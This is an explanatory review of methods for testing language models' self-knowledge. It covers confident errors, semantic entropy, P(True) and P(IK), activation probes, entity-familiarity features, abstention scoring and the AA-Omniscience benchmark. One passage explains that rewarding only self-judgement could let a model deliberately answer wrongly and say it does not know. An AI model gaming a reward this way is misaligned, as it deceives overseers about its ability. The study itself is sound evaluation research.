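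A model may also repeat a wrong answer even when it knows the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) first selected questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy and five sampled attempts. They then asked each question again after a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept those the model now got wrong. They measured certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the certain side of the threshold. *HACK* (2025) found a similar range, 9% to 43%.

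Many of the same questions produced confident errors after both of the introductions that Simhi and colleagues used, so these errors were not just noise. Ten samples from one prompt would have made the model seem sure of a false answer. Asking the question in several ways would reveal at least some of the conflict among its answers.

### Training that raises agreement

Agreement depends on how a model spreads its probability among answers, which can change without the model learning anything, such as when the temperature is lowered. In the earlier example of a model choosing among three answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the share of the most common answer from 60% to 78%, even though that answer is wrong.

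Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* why agreement among a model's answers should match accuracy after pre-training but not necessarily after further training. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a 70% probability on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. It would predict its training text better if it lowered that probability, so pre-training should remove the mismatch. This works only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Later training that rewards preferred responses doesn't penalize overconfidence in the same way.

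They tested this on more than 650 combinations of model, question set and response style. For each question, they drew 50 answers at temperature 1 and treated the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Models with only pre-training were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, while many models with further training were overconfident.

The most direct comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B. The pre-trained version and one fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a third that had also been trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the responses people prefer. This comparison covers only one family of models. Simhi and colleagues saw a similar change in Mistral. About 20% of the pre-trained model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20%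 of the instruction-tuned version's wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.9.

Agreement can therefore be a poor way to compare what two models know. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people collected from GPT-4.1 models for a university course, with 50 answers per question in each run. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time on average, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. But GPT-4.1's most common answer was right on 48% of questions, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1 mini. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time.

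Some of that agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions, which has nothing to do with knowledge of science. The participants also wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with one prompt and known versions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent, and the two models were equally accurate.

Turning on reasoning can also make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using the same parameters each time, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. Reasoning raised this rate for both models on all five sets of mathematics and science questions. On MATH-500, the smaller model's rate rose from 38% to 51%.

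Reasoning also reduced the number of errors, so the errors in the two conditions came from different sets of questions. But the result held in all nine comparisons that had enough questions on which both conditions produced errors. The questions were all problems to work out, and results may differ for recall of facts.

### Questions with several right answers

A model can know a subject well and still give varied answers if the question allows them. Suppose we ask a model to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, and it names each one half the time. Every answer is right, but the semantic entropy is 0.69, more than twice that of a model whose answers split nine to one.

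*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured this effect with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one accepted any of several answers, and one left out details needed to tell what it meant. The experiment tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models and scored how well each measure ranked good responses above bad ones, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. All 16 measures did worse on questions with several acceptable answers than on questions with one. Semantic entropy's average score fell from 0.589 to 0.429.

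Questions with missing details caused the opposite problem. The models almost never asked for clarification. They usually stuck to one interpretation, so their answers agreed more than wrong answers to clear questions did. When these questions were mixed with the single-answer ones, semantic entropy scored 0.444. The level of agreement among answers is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a question is clear.

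### Comparing a small model with a larger one

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from a question having several reasonable answers. More training could remove epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Sampling from one model mixes the two. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) formally treats the semantic entropy of a single model as entirely aleatoric, with epistemic uncertainty appearing only when different possible models are compared.

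In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) compared a small model's uncertainty with that of a much larger model. They looked at the next token in ordinary text instead of whole answers. The words "Vänern is the largest lake in" have essentially one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many. If the small model is unsure of the next token and the larger model is confident, the small model probably lacks knowledge. If both are unsure, there may be no single right continuation.

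They applied this to LLaMA models, using Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended so that the larger model could not have memorized them. They selected tokens where the 7-billion-parameter model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, equivalent to a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens. They labelled a token epistemic if the larger model's entropy was close to zero, and "aleatoric-like" if the larger model's entropy was also between 2 and 3 bits. Then they trained a probe to predict the label from the smaller model's activations alone.

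The AUROC was 0.94 when the larger model had 30 billion parameters and 0.93 when it had 65 billion. A threshold on the small model's own entropy reached only 0.54, so the activations held information that the entropy did not. Probes trained on Wikipedia scored between 0.79 and 0.88 on code, parliamentary proceedings and a question-and-answer site. The test was easier because it left out tokens on which the larger model was moderately unsure. Including them lowered accuracy for the 65-billion-parameter comparison from 85% to about 75%.

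Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs neither training nor a larger model. They took one of the small model's own guesses for the next token, showed the model the text with that guess filled in, and then gave it the original text again. They expected the model to copy the guess if it lacked knowledge, and to ignore it if it recognized several good continuations. The method's AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.71 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but no better than about 0.54 for the Pythia models.

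Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the labels will be wrong when neither model knows a fact, because both will be unsure and the method will treat the question as having no single answer. This could happen often with obscure facts, since most of the facts about Arab culture that one of Aijaz and colleagues' models didn't know were unknown to the others too. A large model can also be confident and wrong. The method therefore identifies what a larger model is sure of, which only approximates what there is to know.

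Later researchers have mostly looked for ambiguity in the question itself:

- *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) describes methods that generate several clarified versions of a question and measure how much the answers change, and others that combine the predictions of several models. Both need many extra runs.
- *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) had a second model read the sampled answers and decide whether they differed because the question was unclear or because the first model lacked knowledge. Clarifying the question greatly reduced disagreement in the first group but had little effect in the second, which supports the second model's judgements.
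- *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even a combination of uncertainty measures could not separate the two causes. Adding a classifier trained to recognize ambiguous questions improved the prediction of errors.

For a test of self-knowledge, it is usually easier to choose questions with one clear answer in the first place.

### Using the same answers twice

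Some researchers use agreement to label questions, while others test it as a signal that the model knows the answer. Doing both at once makes the test circular. Suppose an evaluator labels a question known if at least nine of ten answers agree, and then tests whether the semantic entropy of the same answers predicts the labels. Known questions will have an entropy of at most 0.33 and unknown ones at least 0.50, so the AUROC will be 1 for any model, including one whose answers are all false.

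The same problem can arise less obviously when an evaluator trains a probe on labels based on agreement. A high AUROC then shows only that the activations predict whether the model will repeat itself. Drawing new samples to compute the entropy would not solve this, because a model that repeated a false answer in the first ten samples will probably repeat it in the next ten. The evaluator needs an answer key, or some other independent check of the facts, to find out whether answers that agree are more likely to be correct.

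Even with an answer key, it is still worth using separate samples to decide whether the model knows an answer and to measure agreement. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time and gives a different wrong answer each time it fails. If eight of ten samples happen to be right, the question may count as known, and the same luck will also produce high agreement. Ten new samples would contain only about five right answers on average.

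Farquhar and colleagues took both precautions. They computed entropy from ten answers and graded a separate answer against an answer key. Simhi and colleagues also used a key to establish what the model knew, and measured certainty on answers to a different prompt.

Tan and colleagues also used an answer key, but part of their comparison is circular in a different way. They selected the self-consistent errors because the answers agreed, so semantic entropy, which measures disagreement, was bound to miss them. It distinguished these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors. The number of self-consistent errors is more informative, as is the performance of probes, which distinguished them from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same question set.

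An evaluator without a full answer key can check a random sample of questions by hand. Questions with high agreement deserve the most attention, because their false answers are the most likely to be labeled "known." If 20 of 100 randomly chosen high-agreement answers are wrong, about a fifth of all "known" labels are probably wrong too.

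## Asking the model, or reading its internal states

After labelling the questions, the evaluator needs the model's own judgement of whether it knows each answer. Researchers get this judgement in six main ways, each assuming something different about the model.

| Method | What the evaluator collects | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to abstain | An answer or "I don't know" | The model abstains because it lacks the fact |
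| Yes-or-no question | A reply to "Do you know the answer?" | The reply predicts how the model would do if asked the question itself |
| Stated confidence | A percentage written by the model | The model can express its uncertainty as a number |
| P(True) | The probability of "True" for a proposed answer | Judging one answer shows whether the model knows the fact |
| Trained P(IK) | A probability from an added output | The model learns to predict its own success, not just to spot hard questions |
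| Probe | A score computed from activations before any answer | The score reflects knowledge, not some other property of the question |

The first three methods need only the model's replies. P(True) needs token probabilities, and the last two need labelled questions for training and access to the network's internals.

### Why "I don't know" mixes knowledge with caution

Whether a model abstains depends partly on how well an internal signal separates the questions the model can answer from those it can't. It also depends on how strong that signal must be before the model answers. Developers and users can change this threshold without changing what the model knows.

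Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose the signal follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered at 0 for unknown questions and at 1 for known ones. A model that answers whenever the signal is above −1 abstains on 16% of unknown questions and 2% of known ones. Raising the threshold to 1 increases these rates to 84% and 50%, although the signal is equally informative in both cases.

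Training helps set this threshold. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do I Know This Entity?* that, to reduce false answers, Google trained its Gemma 2 models partly on data that encourages them to decline questions. The prompt also affects the threshold, as Llama-3-8B's results on *Know2Guess* showed.

The language of the question also affects how often a model expresses doubt. For facts a model didn't know, Aijaz and colleagues counted how often at least one of its eight replies expressed doubt. All five models did so more often in Arabic than in English. The rates were 70.1% in Arabic and 21.4% in English for Qwen3.6-35B, and 5.5% and 0.1% for Gemma-4-12B. An evaluator would also need the rates for known facts to tell whether the models were better at recognizing what they didn't know when asked in Arabic, or just more cautious.

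### Asking "do you know the answer?"

A yes-or-no question about whether the model knows the answer separates that judgement from the decision to answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* describes a TriviaQA test that asks this question in a separate conversation from the trivia question, so that the model can't simply defend its earlier answer.

The most obvious score is the share of questions on which the "yes" or "no" matches whether the answer was right. But a model that answers 90% of questions correctly can score 90% by always saying yes. The researchers therefore used a measure called type 2 d′:

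d′ = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(H) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(F)

H is the share of correctly answered questions for which the model said yes, and F is the share of wrongly answered questions for which it said yes. The function Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. A model that says yes equally often for right and wrong answers has a d′ of 0. In the earlier example, if answering counts as a yes, d′ is 1 at both thresholds.

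The table gives results for three commercial models and for one small open model before and after further training. H and F are calculated from the other rates the researchers report.

| Model | Accuracy | Said yes when right (H) | Said yes when wrong (F) | Judgement matched result | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 95% | 77% | 84.7% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 97% | 88% | 90.7% | 0.68 |
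| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 84% | 53% | 81.9% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | 23% | 15% | 62.7% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 51.2% | 71% | 31% | 69.6% | 1.02 |

Of the three commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash's judgements matched its results most often, but it had the lowest d′ because it said yes to 88% of the questions it got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgements matched its results least often, yet it had the highest d′. These models made few errors, so F is based on a small part of the test, and some of their apparent errors could be mistakes in the answer key.

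The researchers then trained five small open models to judge themselves better. A model earned one point for a right answer and one if its "yes" or "no" about whether it knew the answer matched the result. If they had rewarded only the match, a model could have earned full marks by deliberately answering every question wrong and saying "no" each time. The training method, an evolution strategy, makes copies of a model with small random changes to its parameters, scores each copy on both its answers and its self-judgments, and moves the model towards the changes that scored best.

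The five models' d′ ranged from 0.04 to 0.64 before training and from 0.89 to 1.02 afterwards. Qwen2.5-3B then scored slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the comparison is uneven because Qwen2.5-3B had been trained on TriviaQA questions with this reward.

A "yes" or "no" also leaves out some of the information in the model's output. The researchers ranked the questions by P(Yes)/(P(Yes) + P(No)), where P is the probability the model gave each word. For the original Qwen2.5-3B, the AUROC was 0.601, so the probabilities were somewhat informative even though the model answered "no" to most questions. After training, the AUROC was about 0.75 for all three sizes of Qwen2.5 tested.

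A model might answer yes when asked whether it knows something because it recognizes a name in the question. To check this, the researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, and then trained its self-judgement on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while its accuracy stayed at about 51%. General knowledge of the names can't explain this gain, because the events are fictional. But if the test included questions the model had practised, the model may have recognized them without checking whether it could recall the answers.

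### Stated confidence and P(True)

A stated percentage can distinguish a near-certain answer from a hunch, but only if the model can put its uncertainty into numbers. Kadavath and colleagues tried training a model to reply to "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, hoping that worked examples would help it judge unfamiliar kinds of question. They saw no major gains in early experiments and set the method aside, although they thought it worth trying again. In Mason and Anand's later test with invented facts, models' stated confidence ranked answers worse than chance.

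The prompt for P(True) gives the model a question and a proposed answer, such as "George Washington" for the first president of the United States, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A), so the model doesn't have to write a number. When the proposed answer is one of the model's own samples, P(True) measures how the model evaluates its own output.

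Kadavath and colleagues found that models had more trouble judging their own answers than answers written by people. Without worked examples, P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being true, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Models of every size were better at judging answers sampled from smaller models, perhaps because a model finds its own wrong answers the most plausible.

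Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them improved its judgements, particularly when the answers were short. One example lists James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington as possible third presidents, then asks whether Monroe is correct. The samples show which answer the model gives most often, so P(True) in this format partly measures consistency. Evaluators comparing P(True) with semantic entropy should therefore leave out the extra samples, because otherwise the two measures would partly rely on the same evidence.

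P(True) also applies to one answer, whereas the label applies to the whole question. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 60% of its samples. The question counts as known under a 50% threshold, but the model should give a low P(True) to any wrong sample. If the evaluator draws a wrong sample, correct self-evaluation will look like a failure to recognize a known fact. It is safer to compare P(True) with whether the sampled answer is correct, or to average P(True) over several samples before comparing it with the question's label.

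### Training a model to predict P(IK)

P(True) is a model's estimate of the probability that a given answer is correct, which depends on facts about the world. P(IK) estimates whether the model itself will answer a question correctly, so the right value can differ between models. To train a model to estimate P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues added an output, called a value head, that turns the network's activations at the last token of a question into a single probability. They then trained the whole network, not just the value head.

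Each of the 30 sampled answers to a TriviaQA question supplied one label, "I know" if it was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the cross-entropy loss that training minimized was −20 ln p − 10 ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted P(IK). The loss is smallest when 20/p = 10/(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3, the sampled accuracy. Training therefore rewards accurate probabilities even though each label is binary.

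A 52-billion-parameter model trained to predict its own success reached an AUROC of 0.864 on held-out trivia questions, and its probabilities were well calibrated. A model can therefore learn to make this prediction, but because the training changed the network, the result doesn't show that the original model could have reported the same thing when asked. It also doesn't show how much of the prediction comes from recognizing generally hard questions, which Kadavath's team examined in a separate comparison of two models.

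P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%, although the training questions had not included articles. Across TriviaQA, relevant articles raised the average P(IK), and shorter ones raised it more, presumably because the answer was easier to find.

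Kadavath and colleagues added hints to mathematics problems and measured P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer. A model trained on four kinds of task usually gave a higher P(IK) when it saw more of a correct hint. Hints that led to a wrong answer raised P(IK) less, and hints taken from other problems lowered it. P(IK) seems to measure whether the model can answer using everything available to it, including the supplied text. An evaluator who wants to measure only the facts stored in the model should give it the question without supporting text.

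### Reading activations before the model answers

A probe leaves the model unchanged. Aijaz and colleagues used a set of questions split evenly between Arabic and English, and between known and unknown facts. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer, and trained a linear classifier for each layer. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They trained on four fifths of the questions, tested on the rest, and repeated this until every question had been tested.

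| Model | Best layer | AUROC at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 0.953 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 33 of 48 | 0.923 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 39 of 60 | 0.890 |

The models generated no text, so a probe can check a large set of questions quickly. In the team's controls, the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page was little better than the question's length as a predictor, with an AUROC of at most 0.60. When the team matched known and unknown questions by length for Gemma-4-31B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.831, so length may account for a little of the original score but not most of it.

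Another control, which probed layer 0 before the network had processed the question, was less informative. The probes scored about 0.5, but they would have done so even if every label could be predicted from the question's wording. Every prompt ends with the same token from the chat template, so layer 0 holds no information about the question at that position. A better check would be a classifier trained on the words of the questions, like the one that separated the labels in SelfAware and KUQ.

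The test was also easy, because it left out facts that a model recalls only sometimes. Aijaz and colleagues say they have not yet tested the probe on the full range of facts. The AUROC would probably be lower if the test included facts that a model gets right two times in five.

### Probes that follow the model's own judgement

A probe trained to predict which answers are right may instead detect which answers the model judges to be right. These are usually the same answers, so a high AUROC doesn't show which of the two the probe detects. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examines cases where the model's judgement is wrong.

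Lu drew eight answers to each question from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using mathematics problems and questions about which actor appeared in a film. For each question with both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu kept the pair only if the probability of "yes" was at least 70% or at most 30% for each answer. The remaining pairs included right answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently accepted. In Lu's example of a confidently accepted wrong answer, a model says that 14 times 14 is 197, when it is 196, and then gives an 86% probability that its answer is correct.

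A simple probe averages the activations for right answers, subtracts the average for wrong ones, and scores a new answer by how far its activations point in the resulting direction. In all eight of Lu's tests that applied a direction from one subject to the other, wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to score higher than right answers that it rejected, with an AUROC between 0.567 and 0.874 for ranking the endorsed wrong answers first. If the direction represented correctness, the right answers would have scored higher. The activations came from the last token of the answer, before the model saw the question about its belief.

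Lu then calculated separate directions for judgement and correctness. The judgement direction is the average difference between endorsed and rejected answers, with right and wrong answers given equal weight. The correctness direction is the average difference between right and wrong answers, with endorsed and rejected answers given equal weight. On conflict cases from the other subject, the judgement direction predicted the model's judgement with an AUROC of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.167 to 0.441, which is worse than chance.

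The way Lu selected the cases makes this result look more damaging than it is. The model's judgement is wrong in every conflict case, so a probe that draws on the same evidence will tend to be wrong there too, even if it predicts correctness well on ordinary questions. The experiment shows that these probes seldom provide an independent check on the model's judgement, which is a serious problem for using them to catch confident errors. But it doesn't establish that the activations lack information about correctness. Lu notes that the sample doesn't show how common conflicts are in ordinary use, and that other types of probe might behave differently.

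The finding also doesn't apply directly to the probes of Aijaz and colleagues, which read the activations before there is an answer to endorse. But a similar ambiguity could affect them, because a question may produce a sense of confidence whether or not the model knows the answer. An evaluator could test this by separately asking the model "Do you know the answer?" and checking the probe's scores on questions where that reply was wrong.

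A probe that tracks the model's judgement can suit a test of self-knowledge, since that judgement is what the evaluator wants to measure. Using the probe's output as the known or unknown label too would be a mistake.

### Familiar names and missing facts

A model may also confuse recognizing a name with knowing the answer. Ferrando and colleagues studied how Gemma 2 models represent familiar and unfamiliar names. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

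Some features were active almost exclusively on known entities and others almost exclusively on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated known from unknown entities across all four entity types were in the middle layers.

The team then changed the activations to test whether the model used these features. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B abstained on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they prevented the model from producing that feature, it abstained much less often. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced abstention slightly and in one case made the model invent details about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

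These experiments give evidence that an internal signal affects the model's behaviour, which a probe's AUROC can't. However, the changes were large, at about twice the overall size of the activations. Besides altering the model's caution, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made later parts of the network attend less to the name, and that attention is part of how the model retrieves facts about the entity.

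Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of features makes the model reply that it lacks the information to answer. When the question is about someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, known-entity features suppress this default and the model answers. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" doesn't activate them, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model fairly consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

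The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. Suppose a model has often seen an actor's name but has never learned where the actor was born. The name can activate the known-entity features, which suppress the default abstention, and the model will then probably name a plausible town. Anthropic reports that such failures occur without any change to the activations.

A test that contrasts famous people with obscure ones could overstate a model's self-knowledge, because recognizing the names would be enough to do well. To avoid this, an evaluator can ask about several facts for each person and keep only the people for whom the model knows some answers but not others, so that the name alone doesn't predict whether the model knows a given answer.

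Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that an answer would be wrong. For the questions that Gemma 2B attempted, they examined its activations just before it answered. The best single feature predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature is active on phrases such as "remains under investigation" and "was not disclosed". Even when the model failed to abstain, its activations thus contained some information about whether its answer would be wrong.

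### When the methods disagree

The methods can disagree on the same question. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* asked the trivia questions a second time, telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The paper counted an abstention as a "no" and any other reply as a "yes". Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's reply to the separate yes-or-no question matched its actual result on 61.7% of questions. Both that reply and its choice to answer or abstain matched the result on only 34.9%. The two methods therefore disagreed on at least 26.7% of questions.

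Training the models on the yes-or-no question reduced this minimum to 14.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 33.8% to 9.9% for Qwen2.5-3B. It hardly changed for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 21.9% to 22.9%. Improvement on one form of the question can therefore carry over to another, but an evaluator can't assume it will.

Ferrando and colleagues saw a similar conflict in Gemma 2 2B. The model declined some questions about unknown entities, but when asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards yes even for unknown ones. Strengthening or weakening its internal familiarity signal changed the reply only slightly. The answer to a direct question about knowledge may depend more on a tendency to say yes than on the signal that controls abstention.

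The widest gap is between probe results and abstention. A probe separated Gemma-4-12B's known and unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.923, yet the model expressed doubt about at most 5.5% of its unknown facts in either language. The activations may contain a usable signal that rarely affects the model's replies because of where its threshold for abstaining is set. Or the probe may rely on patterns in the questions that the model doesn't use to decide whether to answer.

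Changing the prompt could help separate these explanations. If a stronger invitation to abstain made Gemma-4-12B decline mainly questions about facts it didn't know, that would suggest the model can act on some signal of its own ignorance. If it declined questions about known and unknown facts equally often, the prompt would have only made it more cautious, and the probe's high score would be a poor guide to how the model behaves for users.

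## Scoring answers and abstentions

Most ways of scoring a model's answers and abstentions mix how much the model knows with how cautious it is, so two reasonable scores can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

### What each score requires

Suppose a model takes a test of N questions, answers c correctly and w wrongly, and abstains on the other a.

| Score | Formula | What the evaluator needs |
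|---|---|---|
| Correct-abstention rate | Abstentions on unknown questions ÷ all unknown questions | Known/unknown labels |
| Over-abstention rate | Abstentions on known questions ÷ all known questions | Known/unknown labels |
| Coverage | (c + w)/N | A record of which questions the model attempted |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | c/(c + w) | Graded answers |
| Net score | 100 × (c − w)/N | Graded answers |
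| Hallucination rate | w/(w + a) | Graded answers |
| AUROC | Share of pairs ranked correctly, with ties counting half | Confidence scores, plus labels or graded answers |
| Calibration error | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Stated probabilities and graded answers |
| Brier score | Average of (p − y)² | Stated probabilities and graded answers |

The two abstention rates need labels because whether an abstention is right depends on whether the model could have answered the question. In the earlier made-up test of 100 questions, the rates were 70% and 10%.

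Scores based on graded answers avoid labelling errors, but they don't show what the model would have said if it hadn't abstained. On *Know2Guess*, Meng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B attempted 51.4% of the questions and was right on 53.5% of those. Qwen3.5-9B attempted 77.2% and was right on 50.2%. Qwen3-8B was slightly more accurate on the questions it attempted, but the labels show that it abstained on far more of the answerable questions.

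An evaluator can use AUROC to score P(IK) by comparing known questions with unknown ones, or to score confidence in particular answers by comparing right answers with wrong ones. The second comparison leaves out every question on which the model abstained. A model that abstains whenever it is very unsure removes the cases that are easiest to classify, so its AUROC may fall because it abstains well. Making every model answer every question avoids this.

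### Scores for stated confidence

To compute calibration error, an evaluator sorts the n answers into groups, often ten, by stated confidence and calculates Σ (n<sub>b</sub>/n) |A<sub>b</sub> − C<sub>b</sub>|. n<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in group b, A<sub>b</sub> is the share of them that are right, and C<sub>b</sub> is their average confidence. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in half its answers, of which 80% are right, and 60% in the other half, of which 50% are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points in both groups, so the calibration error is 0.10.

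Meng and colleagues asked models to state a confidence from 0 to 100. For the five models with the highest reliability, calibration error ranged from 0.42 to 0.57. Most of that variation may come from accuracy. If a model is overconfident in every group of answers, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy on attempted questions. On that assumption, the five models' average confidence ranged only from 89% to 98%, while their accuracy on attempted questions ranged from 34% to 54%.

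The Brier score uses the earlier formula for forecasts, with y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It depends on calibration, ranking and accuracy. The table compares Cacioli's two hypothetical models with a third that is right 98% of the time and always states 98% confidence.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 |
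| 95% when right, 60% when wrong | 80% | 1 | 0.16 | 0.074 |
| Always 98% | 98% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.020 |

The model that varies its confidence is less accurate and worse calibrated than the one that always states 90%, but it has a better (lower) Brier score. The model that always states 98% has the best Brier score of all, even though its confidence doesn't help a user find its errors. Brier scores are therefore a poor way to compare models' self-knowledge unless the models are about equally accurate.

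A curve of error against coverage, the share of answers kept, shows what a user would gain by discarding doubtful answers. The evaluator ranks the answers from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the top answers at every possible cutoff. The model that always states 90% gives no basis for ranking its answers, so its error rate stays at about 10% at any coverage. The model that varies its confidence makes no errors up to 80% coverage, after which its error rate climbs to 20% at full coverage. The curves cross at 89% coverage, so the model that always states 90% is better for a user who needs nearly every question answered, and the other is better for a user who can do without a fifth of the answers.

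Each model's answers and abstentions in *Know2Guess* give only one point on such a curve, so we can't tell from them whether Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-9B would make fewer errors if both attempted the same number of questions.

### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, November 2025) uses graded answers and no known/unknown labels. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones. The researchers also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough.

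Models answer without tools or supporting text. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct because it is not precise enough, and 28.0 is incorrect.

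Both main scores, the net score and the hallucination rate, count a partial answer the same as an abstention. The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100.

Only three of the first 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%, so their net scores were roughly 0 and −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of only 26%, but it answered just 16% of all questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly.

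A model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but note that even the model that abstained the most attempted 42% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published. It also corrected unclear questions and added new ones, for a total of 3,000. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

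In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on both net score (67) and accuracy (79%). Two Gemini 4 models, including Gemini 4 Carbon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate can be calculated from its other two scores. It answered 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67%. It therefore answered about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions incorrectly. Of the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 12/21, or 57%. Because the two scores are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

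Published rates for older models support this method. Claude 4.1 Opus's accuracy of 36% and net score of 4.8 imply a hallucination rate of 49%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, reports 48%, a difference within rounding error.

Net scores can also be calculated from accuracy and hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the original version, compared with 65.4% and 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.1 was therefore wrong on 23.8% of all questions and Fable 5 on 22.0%. Both net scores are 43.4, which agrees with Artificial Analysis' statement that the models were level. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was nine points higher, but it gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions, which cancel out when wrong answers are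 subtracted from right ones.

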